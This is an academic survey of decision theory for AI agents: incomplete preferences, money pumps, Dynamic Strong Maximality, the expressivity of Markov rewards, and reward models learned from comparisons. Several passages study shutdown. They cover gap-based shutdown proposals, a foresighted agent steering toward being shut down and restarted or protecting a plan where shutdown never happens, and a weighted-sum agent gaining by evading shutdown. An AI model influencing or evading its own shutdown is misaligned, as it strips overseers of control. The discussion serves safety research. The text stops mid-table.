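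The argument fails without transitivity. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C, but the agent has a gap between A and C. If it has turned down A, the policy forbids B and allows C, so it has to take C even though it prefers B. The argument also depends on foresight. If the agent gives up A for B and a landslide then closes B's road, the only options left may be A− and an even more expensive version of A, both of which the policy forbids. Thornley replies that the loss in such cases comes from what the agent did not know, so it isn't evidence of a fault in its preferences.

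A defender of the money pump can also object that Thornley's policy violates decision-tree separability, which Gustafsson's pumps assume. An agent that holds B can no longer get A, so under separability A should have no bearing on whether the agent may take A−. The plan that protects an agent with circular preferences from being pumped also violates separability, but it requires the agent to refuse a swap it wants. Thornley's policy only requires an agent with incomplete preferences to use its history to choose between options it does not rank. That seems a minor requirement, and someone who predicts that advanced agents will have complete preferences would need to explain why advanced agents would not meet it.

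As stated, the policy considers only options the agent has already turned down, so it does not cover the sweetening pump, in which the agent misses A without ever having turned it down. Under Thornley's more general version, the Caprice Rule, the agent compares whole series of trades. It rules out a series if another available one has a result at least as good on each of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. The delivery agent has one utility function for each hourly rate in the firm's range. The rule stops it from ending up with A− in either pump.

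### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen gives a formal rule of this kind and proves results about how agents that follow it behave. It extends Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley proposed for agents with incomplete preferences. Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any option that it ranks equal to an eliminated one, and repeats this until nothing changes. Bradley's teacher, for example, ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, but does not rank Ann against Carol. The first step alone would let the teacher pick Carol, but the second eliminates her because she ties with Bob.

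Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies this to plans. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point it might reach. At any point, the agent may follow a plan if the plan passes two tests:

1. It survives Strong Maximality among the plans that are still available.
2. No plan that was available earlier was better than it, even if the agent can no longer follow that plan.

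In the single-souring pump, the delivery agent begins with three plans: keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and end with A−.

| Point in the series | Available results | Fails test 1 | Fails test 2 | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first offer | A, B, A− | A− | A− | A or B |
| After swapping A for B | B, A− | Neither | A− | B |

At the second offer, the first test would let the agent take A−, because the agent has a preferential gap between A− and B. The second test rules this out because A was available at the start. The sweetening pump has the same possible outcomes, and the agent again eliminates A− first. But here the agent already holds A−, so it has to accept B. It can then keep B or swap it for A.

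How an agent uses such a rule depends on how it plans. Philosophers distinguish three kinds of chooser, and Petersen considers each.

| Chooser | Method | Avoids dominated plans when it knows all the offers | Avoids them under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Picks a plan it likes at every step and may change it later | Yes | Yes, if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent would do afterwards |
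| Sophisticated | Reasons backwards from the last choice | Yes | Yes, without that condition |
| Resolute | Picks a plan at the start and keeps to it | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition |

Petersen proves that, for naive choosers, a plan is permissible at a later point if and only if it was permissible at the start. The agent can therefore reconsider as often as it likes without undoing its earlier decisions. The condition on uncertainty fails if, for example, a carrier offers a discount only to customers that it predicts will not cancel. Naive choosers with complete preferences have the same difficulty, so gaps in preferences do not cause it.

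A sophisticated chooser cannot reason backwards from a choice that it might make either way. An existing solution is to work through the series once for each possible choice and then compare the results. Petersen shows that this is not enough with Strong Maximality alone, since each step compares only the options at that point, but works with DSM. The proofs for choices under uncertainty also assume that the agent's preferences among plans stay the same as it moves through the series, and that it weighs the possible results of a plan by their probabilities.

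The results show that agents can avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences, but not that agents with preferential gaps will adopt DSM or keep those gaps.

### The case for completing preferences

John Wentworth thought that a system with incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy, until another AI safety researcher, Nate Soares, changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a system has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences. They model the system as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade.

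In their example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They receive a few random offers to exchange their pizza for another. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. Yet both would like to move from mushroom to pepperoni, which they can do by signing a contract in which each gives up one veto. Their joint preferences are then complete, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

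A non-random contract between committee members may favour one of them, depending on which offers are common. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. For example, suppose the delivery agent is a committee of two, one valuing an hour at $15 and the other at $25. Both prefer A to A−, but the first prefers A− to B and the second prefers B to A. Each day 100 parcels start on A− with an offer of B, and the first member vetoes all of these swaps. Another 200 start on B with an offer of A, and the second member vetoes all of those.

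Suppose they agree to always accept B in place of A− and to toss a coin at the start of each day to decide whether to accept A in place of B.

| | Routes used | Total at $15 an hour | Total at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 100 A−, 200 B | $80,000 | $102,000 |
| Contract, heads (accept A) | 100 B, 200 A | $77,000 | $103,000 |
| Contract, tails (refuse A) | 300 B | $81,000 | $99,000 |
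| Contract, average | 200 B, 100 A | $79,000 | $101,000 |

Each toss leaves one member worse off than it would be without the contract, but both save $1,000 a day on average. The average number of parcels on B stays the same, and the only net effect is to move 100 parcels from A− to A.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever a system prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third, a pattern they call strong incompleteness. They show that without this pattern, the options fall into groups that form a single ranking, and giving every member of a group the same utility describes the system's preferences. Strongly incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, because the system can always do better by filling in some of the gaps, and it stops only when it is a utility maximiser.

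They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. Oddly, the subagents look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they looked ahead while trading, they might want a mushroom pizza just to trade it to a vegetarian for a sausage one, and they would value it less as time ran out. The contract would then have to specify a policy that changes over time. The subagents might also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no set of probabilities that suits both. Other critics add that contracts can be expensive to make, and that traders with private information cannot always agree on trades that would benefit everyone. These last two points seem more serious for a market of separate traders than for a single agent.

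### Whether foresight makes the contract unnecessary

Thornley objects that the gain comes from replacing a bad rule. Wentworth and Lorell's committee refuses any trade that one member dislikes, without considering what might follow. An agent that followed the Caprice Rule and knew the day's 300 offers would compare plans for the whole day. It could move 100 parcels from A− to B and another 100 from B to A. This leaves 200 parcels on B and 100 on A, which is better than refusing every swap, whatever the hourly rate. The agent gets the $1,000 without needing a contract or a coin flip.

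An agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss while keeping its gaps, and one that does not look ahead will not notice the loss, so the loss gives neither a reason to change its preferences. As Wentworth and Lorell mention, a designer or a training process might still look ahead on the agent's behalf and shape its preferences, even if the agent considers only the current offer. This is plausible for learned agents, but the argument is then about training rather than about what an advanced agent would do to itself.

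Even then, completing the preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between A and B and does not foresee the swap that one of them would allow. In half of the cases, taking B would let it swap to a version of A that is $10 cheaper. In the other half, taking A would let it swap to a version of B that is $10 cheaper. If the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of missing a cheaper version of the option it took is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. If the first case has a probability of 60%, always taking B reduces that chance to 40%. Teaching the agent to look ahead would reduce it to zero.

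Wentworth has a good answer to this, which is that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which trades it will be able to make. Small decision trees with fixed offers leave this out. Thornley replies that the agent can treat uncertain offers as gambles. For example, an agent with A− can treat swapping to B as a gamble if the swap brings a one-in-four chance of being offered A, which it would accept.

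| | $15 an hour | $20 an hour | $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A− | $260 | $310 | $360 |
| Swap to B, average total | $265 | $300 | $335 |

The agent has a gap between keeping A− and swapping it for the gamble, so it may keep A−. Another critic objects that keeping A− looks like a mistake, because the swap gives the agent something it prefers to A− if the offer of A comes, and something it does not rank against A− if not. But this objection relies on treating states with a gap as neutral, the rule that led to circular preferences among Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles. The table also shows that, at $15 an hour, the agent would pay $5 more on average if it swapped.

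### Whether the gaps fill in over time

A harder objection is that agents avoid dominated strategies only by behaving as if their preferences were complete. On the day with 300 parcels, every plan that the Caprice Rule permits is the best plan at some hourly rate between $15 and $25. Once the agent has started on one of these plans, an observer could describe the agent as having had that rate all along. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, using "trammelling" for cases where repeated choice shrinks the set of options that an agent may choose.

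His reply distinguishes between the choices that an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require and the choices the agent actually makes. Suppose a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and the two are in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it chose its direction arbitrarily and could have gone the other way.

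The distinction affects predictions. Let A+ and B+ be routes A and B with a $10 discount. The agent must send one parcel by A or B+ and a second by A+ or B.

| First parcel | Second parcel | Hours | Bill | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 20 | $190 | Less than $17.50 |
| B+ | A+ | 16 | $260 | $17.50 to $22.50 |
| B+ | B | 12 | $350 | More than $22.50 |
| A | B | 16 | $280 | Never best |

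DSM permits the first three plans. Someone who assumed the agent was indifferent between A and B+ would conclude that it preferred A+ to B and wrongly rule out the third plan. Once the agent has chosen, an observer can always find a rate that fits its choices, but nobody could have known that rate beforehand.

Wentworth, responding to Petersen, thinks this redefines the problem. In his view, an agent that follows DSM somehow picks one of the permitted plans at the first step, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It could have picked another plan, but that does not help someone who has to deal with the agent afterwards.

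The disagreement matters because Thornley proposes to use gaps to build agents that have no preference about when they are shut down, in the hope that they will not spend resources on preventing or causing shutdown. If an agent picks a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then protects that plan, the gap has not served this purpose. Petersen answers that the permitted plans matter because an agent with several of them does not mind shifting probability from one to another. He agrees that DSM is not sufficient, and notes that Thornley's proposal puts further conditions on the agent.

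The sweetening pump supports Wentworth's position here. An agent that starts with A− and foresees an offer of A has to swap to B first, although it does not prefer B to A−. If the agent keeps running in A− and A but is shut down for a while in B, a foresighted agent would arrange to be shut down and restarted. Petersen points out that it would still be free to stay at B. But it would not be free to stay at A−, so a gap between two options does not guarantee that the agent won't try to influence which one it gets. A designer who wants that guarantee has to get it from another requirement.

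Petersen accepts that gaps can close when the agent receives offers it had never considered. Suppose the agent knows only of A and B, takes B, and is then offered A−. If it refuses anything worse than an option it could have had, it will always refuse A−, as if it preferred B to A−, so its earlier choice has closed the gap between them. No gap closes if the surprise is only a new chance to choose among options the agent already knew about.

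He proves a limit on this effect. Suppose a charity's agent can rank any two grants to schools and any two grants to hospitals, but never a school grant against a hospital grant, whatever the amounts. Whatever offers appear, the best school grant and the best hospital grant are never ruled out, and the agent may choose either whenever both are available. In general, if the options form classes and the agent can rank everything within a class but nothing across classes, at least as many options stay open in this way as there are classes. The proof assumes transitive preferences and no chance events.

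The limit does not apply to the delivery agent, because its options do not form classes. The agent ranks a ten-hour route for $75 above both A and B, since that route is better at every rate in the firm's range, but it cannot rank A against B. Petersen also proves, without assuming classes, that the choice stays open if the agent ranks none of the available options against each other and no option it could ever rank is better than any of them. That seldom helps a delivery firm, which can nearly always imagine a cheaper route. So the proofs are more reassuring about gaps between different kinds of outcome than about gaps that come from an imprecise price.

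Gaps might also disappear because the agent has no reason to keep them. An agent that prefers X to Y will usually resist a change that would make it prefer Y, since it would then choose what it now considers worse. But the delivery agent could adopt a fixed rate of $20 an hour without ever choosing what it now considers worse. Thornley regards this as a serious limitation of his proposal. One remedy he suggests is to train agents to value their current pattern of preferences, though he would not want to rely on it.

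A related objection is that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps in its preferences can build a similarly capable agent without them, and that the second will often be simpler. An agent with a fixed rate needs no list of refused options and no rule for comparing plans. This is probably true, and it is a reason to expect complete preferences where designers have no use for gaps. But the two agents can behave differently. An agent with gaps can refuse to pay a dollar to move between A and B in either direction, and also refuse to pay a dollar to move between A and B+. An agent with a fixed rate can't do both, because if A and B tie, B+ is $10 better than A, and the agent will pay up to $10 for it.

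### What the policy demands of a learned agent

An agent that follows Thornley's policy needs to remember what it has turned down. Suppose it has B and is offered A−. If it gave up A to get B, it must refuse, but if it started with B, it may accept. A trained policy that receives only the current route and the current offer cannot tell these cases apart. It could avoid ending up with A− after giving up A by always refusing A−, but then it would no longer have a preferential gap between A− and B. The agent doesn't need to remember every option it has turned down. If it has turned down both A and A−, it only needs to remember A, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. A resolute agent could store its plan instead.

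The memory also has to cover every decision that affects the result. If a firm runs two copies of an agent that do not share their records, one copy might swap A for B and hand the booking to the other, which might then swap B for A−. The firm has then lost $10, even though neither copy has violated the policy.

Foresight is harder to provide. Software usually plans by dynamic programming, which finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on, storing one value for each situation. This works if the best way to continue depends only on the present situation. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that this condition fails for agents that depart from expected utility and let options they can no longer reach affect their choices, so ordinary dynamic programming can't be used for them. Jaffray treats resolute choice as cooperation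 between the agent's successive selves, and proposes ways to carry it out that still avoid dominated strategies and remain practical to compute. Learned agents face the same difficulty because value functions rest on the same step-by-step logic. A designer can make that logic valid again by counting the refused options as part of the situation, but the number of situations to learn about then grows quickly.

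Finally, the agent needs a way to represent a gap. A single score for each route cannot do this, because equal scores mean a tie. The delivery agent could store its range of hourly rates, or just each route's total at $15 and at $25, since a route that is cheaper at both ends of the range is cheaper everywhere in between. It would then choose in two stages, first eliminating any route that another route beats and then using some other criterion to pick from the rest. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes people as choosing in a similar way, often with some randomness in the second stage. It also criticises the usual methods of collecting preference data for machine learning, including for language models, because they make people choose between options that they cannot compare. If the firm's staff have to pick A or B in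 every training example, the data will record a preference even where the firm has none, and an agent trained on it may never learn that the gap exists.

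## What a reward function must represent

A reinforcement-learning agent receives one number at each step, and a single number cannot represent a preferential gap. Under the reward hypothesis, proposed by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, this is no real restriction, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of such numbers. If that were unconditionally true, a designer could express any preferences as a reward.

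### Which preferences a reward can express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a reward function can represent preferences. It starts from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives every history a utility. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. This reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past. Designers normally use a Markov reward instead, which depends only on the latest step.

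A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a condition on time, which Bowling and colleagues call Temporal γ-Indifference. For example, a driver may have to pay a toll before a parcel arrives, and the parcel may be on time or late. A coin decides what happens.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Toll, then on time | Late |
| Second gamble | On time | Toll, then late |

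Both gambles give a half chance of a toll and a half chance of arriving on time. Without discounting, the condition requires the agent to be indifferent between them, so the toll must matter equally whether the agent then arrives on time or late. If the rewards are −5 for the toll, 20 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, both gambles have an expected total reward of 7.5.

With discounting, a step can make later differences matter less. The number γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the factor by which step t shrinks them. If the toll has a factor of one half, the toll branch in each gamble needs a probability of two thirds instead of one half for the two gambles to tie. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if some utility u represents them and has the form

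u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and h is the rest of the history. The theorem also has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean.

A customer who doesn't mind a toll when the parcel is on time, but resents paying one for a late parcel, prefers the first gamble. The toll makes punctuality matter more to this customer, and no factor between 0 and 1 can represent that increase. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a weaker condition, that preferences be memoryless, meaning that putting the same step in front of two histories never reverses the preference between them. Memoryless preferences also yield a reward for each step and a multiplier on the future, but the multiplier can exceed 1, so the condition allows this customer's preferences.

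The delivery firm's preferences violate completeness, but any reward a designer writes for it will either rank one of routes A and B above the other or score them equally.

### Tasks that depend on the past

Designers often think of a task as a way of behaving rather than a ranking of histories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of histories. For each kind, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

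One of their examples has the structure "exactly one of the two". A firm sends one parcel in the morning and one in the afternoon, and wants to use carriers X and Y once each, in either order. A Markov reward assigns each carrier a number for the morning (m) and a number for the afternoon (n).

| Policy | Acceptable | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | Yes | m(X) + n(Y) |
| Y, then X | Yes | m(Y) + n(X) |
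| X both times | No | m(X) + n(X) |
| Y both times | No | m(Y) + n(Y) |

The two acceptable totals add up to m(X) + m(Y) + n(X) + n(Y), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the unacceptable ones, and if they tie for best, all four policies tie. The same problem arises if a robot on a grid may pick any direction but must always move in that direction, and its reward depends only on its current position and move.

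These preferences violate the condition on time because the better carrier for the afternoon depends on the morning's choice. A simple fix here is to count the morning's carrier as part of the afternoon's situation. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists other formalisms that can express this kind of ordering, including reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, and temporal logic, which states conditions on the order of events.

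In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the only acceptable policy avoids a certain place but would act in a particular way if it were there. A policy that differs only in what it would do there earns the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. That assumption is reasonable when only results matter, but less so for a designer who cares how an agent would behave in an emergency that never occurs in its training environment.

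Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, a Markov reward could express only some of these sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that, for a finite and fully known environment, finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both.

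*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the practical example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to its starting point. In a known road network, a designer can penalise every place from which there is no way back. The same penalties are wrong in another network, because they depend on where the agent goes and not on whether it could return.

### Risk and limits on averages

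Many people would take a reward of 5 for certain over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total, so that each further unit adds less. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot get this effect by rewriting the Markov reward. If two such rewards rank all histories identically, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one total is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A rewritten reward therefore cannot apply a logarithm, or any other standard risk-averse function, to the original total. The theorem covers all conceivable histories, not just those possible in one environment. If each final state in a particular environment reveals how the agent got there, a designer who knows that environment in detail could give each final state whatever reward produces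 the effect.

The reason is again that the agent needs memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to take 0 or 1. Suppose its goal is to maximize its average total minus three times the variance. If it always takes 1, its total is 1 or 2, so the average is 1.5, the variance is 0.25, and the score is 0.75. If it takes the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, and so is its score. To follow this better policy, the agent must remember the first reward. Adding that reward to its description of its situation solves the problem.

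A limit on an average causes a different violation. For example, a firm wants the cheapest plan that keeps late parcels to at most 5% on average.

| Plan | Cost | Late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 4% |
| 2 | $60 | 8% |
| 3 | $120 | 0% |
| Even mixture of 1 and 3 | $110 | 2% |
| Even mixture of 2 and 3 | $90 | 4% |

The firm prefers plan 1 to plan 2 because plan 2 breaks the limit. If it mixes each of them with plan 3, both mixtures are within the limit, and it prefers the one that contains plan 2. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function can represent the firm's goal, however much history it can depend on. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can also violate continuity.

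### Several objectives in one number

The usual way to give an agent several objectives is scalarisation, which combines them into one number. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a rule for trading off several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards also expresses it. They require the reward to reproduce the rule's whole ranking of policies because training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation.

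A weighted sum with positive weights never selects a Pareto-dominated option. Let option x have scores x₁, …, xₖ and option y have scores y₁, …, yₖ, with weights w₁, …, wₖ all above zero. If x dominates y, then xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every objective and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one. The difference between their totals is

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + wₖ(xₖ − yₖ).

No term is negative, and the term for objective j is positive, so x has the higher total and y can't have the highest. The proof works for any positive weights, including badly chosen ones. It fails if a weight is zero, because x and y can then tie. It also assumes that the agent computes the totals correctly. An agent whose estimates are off by $15 could pick A− over A, because A costs only $10 less.

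The converse does not hold, since some undominated options are not the best under any weighting. Suppose three options have scores (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). None dominates another. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are 4w, 4(1 − w) and 1.5. One of the first two totals is always at least 2, so the third option never has the highest total. Whether this is a defect depends on what the scores mean. A coin flip between the first two options averages (2, 2), so the third is a poor choice for someone who will face the decision many times and cares only about averages. But if the scores are meals delivered to two shelters tonight, a charity may well prefer the third option because it feeds people at both.

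Two other rules for combining objectives give different results. A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important objective and uses the next only to break ties. A worst-objective rule judges each option by its lowest score on any objective.

| Rule | Choice from the three | Rules out dominated options | Needs a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, positive weights | (4, 0) or (0, 4) | Yes | Yes |
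| Lexicographic, first objective first | (4, 0) | Yes | No |
| Worst objective | (1.5, 1.5) | Not always | Yes |

The lexicographic rule respects dominance because the dominant option scores higher on the first objective where the two options differ. But the rule gives up any amount of the second objective for the smallest gain in the first, so it would choose (4, 0) over (3.99, 1000). The worst-objective rule treats (1, 1) and (1, 5) as tied, since both have a lowest score of 1, so it may choose the dominated option, (1, 1). A designer can fix this by breaking ties on the next-lowest score.

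Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward expresses either rule, except in degenerate cases. If an agent can serve one of two customers at each step and wants the worse-served one to do as well as possible, it should serve whichever is behind, so it has to remember whom it has served. The lexicographic rule violates continuity, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for it. These limits apply to single rewards, not to reinforcement learning in general, and researchers have built algorithms for several such rules. Skalse and Abate suggest that if a rule is a smooth function of the expected totals, an agent could learn it by adjusting its policy in directions that increase that function.

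*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that at least one objective, obeying an instruction to shut down, should have lexicographic priority. In a weighted sum, obedience would earn a fixed bonus. If that bonus is worth ten tasks, an agent with eleven tasks left gains by evading shutdown. An infinite bonus also fails, because adding a task's value to infinity changes nothing, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad. Lexicographic priority avoids both problems because the agent compares options on obedience first and uses task value only to break ties. The paper concedes that strict priority is harder to apply to vaguer rules. An agent that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident.

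### Features that the objective leaves out

The proof about weighted sums covers only the objectives in the sum. The delivery agent's total includes hours and dollars, so the agent never picks a route that is worse on one of these and no better on the other. The user also cares about damage to the parcel, but the total omits it, so the proof does not rule out a choice that risks more damage without saving time or money.

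| Vehicle | Hours | Bill | Chance of damage | Agent's total at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded van | 10 | $100 | 1% | $300 |
| Open truck | 10 | $100 | 8% | $300 |

The truck is dominated by the user's standard, because it is worse in one respect and better in none. The two vehicles tie under the agent's objective, so booking the truck would not violate dominance by the agent's own standard. If the agent breaks ties by taking the first option on the list, it will book the truck whenever the site lists the truck first. Better planning would not help, because the vehicles would still tie.

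If the truck costs $1 less, the agent strictly prefers it. The truck is then not strictly dominated, since it is cheaper. But the user is worse off, because a damage rate seven percentage points higher means an expected loss of $14 on a $200 parcel.

If a reward function omits a feature the user cares about but gives the others positive weight, the agent can choose a dominated option only when it scores that option and the better one equally. The better option is at least as good on every feature the user cares about, including those in the reward function, so the agent never scores it lower. Adding a feature the user does not care about is worse, because the agent may then score a dominated option higher. If the developers include a $2 bonus for bookings with a partner company, the agent will pay that company $1 more for the same route, time and risk of damage. To guarantee that the agent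 avoids options that are dominated by the user's standard, the reward function must give positive weight to everything the user cares about and no weight to anything else.

A reward function needs only a rough penalty for damage to rule out dominated choices, but it needs a more accurate one to get the trade-offs right. Abel and colleagues quote a remark by other researchers that "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall" is hard. But when the bills are equal, a penalty of one cent per percentage point of damage is enough to make the agent choose the van. When the truck is $1 cheaper, the penalty has to be at least 15 cents. A fair trade-off for a $200 parcel needs a penalty near $2.

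The agent also needs information about the feature. Bowling and colleagues allow for designers who observe more than the agent, such as a firm that inspects each parcel on arrival. The firm can lower the reward for damaged parcels, but if the agent cannot see which vehicle it is booking, it cannot learn to avoid the truck.

### Reward models learned from comparisons

People can often recognise a better result without being able to list what makes it better. This is a reason to learn the reward from their comparisons, which may reflect features that designers forgot. The most common training objective uses the Bradley–Terry formula, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The formula gives a 73% chance that a person chooses the answer with the higher reward if the two rewards differ by 1, and an 88% chance if they differ by 2. Each comparison in the data adds a penalty of log(1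 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and training minimises the total penalty.

The formula assumes completeness, because every answer has a reward and any two rewards can be compared. It also assumes more than transitivity, because differences in reward add up. If people choose x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time, the formula implies that they choose x over z 88% of the time. The model misrepresents data that don't fit these assumptions. For example, if majorities of two-thirds prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the model represents the cycle as a three-way tie.

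*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also considers that different people may have different preferences. It cites a proof that comparisons between two answers cannot reveal what types of people are in the population. Suppose half the people in one population rank three answers x, y, z and half rank them z, y, x, while in another population half rank them y, x, z and half z, x, y. If each person judges a single pair, every comparison splits evenly in both populations. But y is everyone's second choice in the first population, and in the second it is the first choice of half the people and the last choice of the rest. Rankings of all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

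### How training can break a unanimous preference

A reward model can also rank two answers against the wishes of everyone who supplied the data. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, which compute a weighted sum of an answer's features. In an example adapted from the paper, two-thirds of the people like long, polite answers, while the other third want short answers and do not care about politeness. Length is measured in hundreds of words.

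| Answer | Length | Politeness | Majority's score (length + politeness) | Minority's score (−length) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1.40 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.468 |
| R′ | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.01 | −0.99 | 0.463 |

Everyone prefers R′ to R. The majority likes the extra politeness more than it misses the one word, and the minority likes the shorter answer. But a model trained on comparisons among P, Q and R gives R the higher reward.

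The cause is that a comparison records which option won but not by how much. P beats Q and Q beats R, each by two votes to one, so the best fit makes the reward gap between P and Q the same as the gap between Q and R. P and Q differ by 100 words, while Q and R differ by 100 words and a unit of politeness. The model can make the gaps equal only by giving politeness no weight, so the reward it learns depends only on length, at about 0.47 per hundred words.

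Adding the pair R and R′ to the training data may not correct this. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each answer, which leaves the balance among the original comparisons almost unchanged. Two near-copies have almost equal rewards, so ranking them wrongly increases the training loss very little.

The result is consistent with the proof about weighted sums because the learned reward is not a sum of people's scores with positive weights. Getting 0.47 × length from the two groups' scores requires a weight of zero on the majority's score and −0.47 on the minority's. A sum with positive weights on both groups would have ranked R′ above R.

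Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a broad family of convex penalties, including the Bradley–Terry one. The same rules can also fail to reproduce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when a linear reward could express that ranking. If the model can assign any reward to each answer, and people compare all pairs equally often, training respects unanimity and ranks answers by how often they win, as in the voting method called the Borda count. Training can violate unanimity when the model has to generalise from features with a limited set of functions.

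More flexible models do not remove the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. The paper's example for a polynomial of degree d uses three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 answers, or eight answers for degree 2. A larger model can fit those eight, but it will violate unanimity on another set of answers. These are worst cases, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The results show that the training method does not guarantee unanimity, but they do not show that large reward models often violate it.

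Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the failure matters even though thousands of raters rarely all agree, because the voters can be principles instead of people. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, uses a written list of principles to guide comparisons. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity means that one answer is better on all three, which is Pareto dominance. A model that fails here can give a higher reward to an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

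There are two proposed repairs. Ge and colleagues replace the penalty with a voting rule. It scores each answer by the number of others it beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top, considering only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. The rule must require unanimity explicitly, because they prove that no linear rule based only on which answer wins each majority vote can guarantee it. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data. Comparisons have more influence on the learned weights when the answers are very different or when many comparisons share a direction. In the example, all three comparisons involve length and only two involve politeness. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart, then linear rewards respect unanimous preferences under suitable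 assumptions. Real data sets are far from this ideal, but developers can choose which answers people compare, so this repair fits more easily into existing practice.

### Learning pairwise preferences without a reward

Nash Learning from Human Feedback drops the assumption that a single reward explains people's choices. Developers train a model to predict how often people choose one answer over another. They then treat alignment as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when people prefer its answer. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x by equal margins, this policy gives each answer a third of the time, without taking the cycle as evidence that the answers are equally good. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the solution matches maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1980s.

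This method respects unanimity if the predictions are accurate and each person has a transitive ranking. Suppose everyone prefers x to y. Anyone who prefers y to a third answer z then also prefers x to z, so x does at least as well as y against every other answer. x also beats y. A policy that sometimes gave y would therefore lose to one that gave x instead, so the solution never gives y.

The drawback is that each answer no longer has a single number, so a developer cannot look up how good an answer is on its own. For any one pair of answers, the model's output also doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from a tie.

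### What forced choices do to the data

A Bradley–Terry model does more than turn gaps into ties. Suppose a user has a gap between routes A and B and another between B and A−. The user picks at random within each of these pairs but always chooses A over A−. If each of the three pairs appears equally often in the data, the best fit is as follows.

| Comparison | User's choices | Fitted model |
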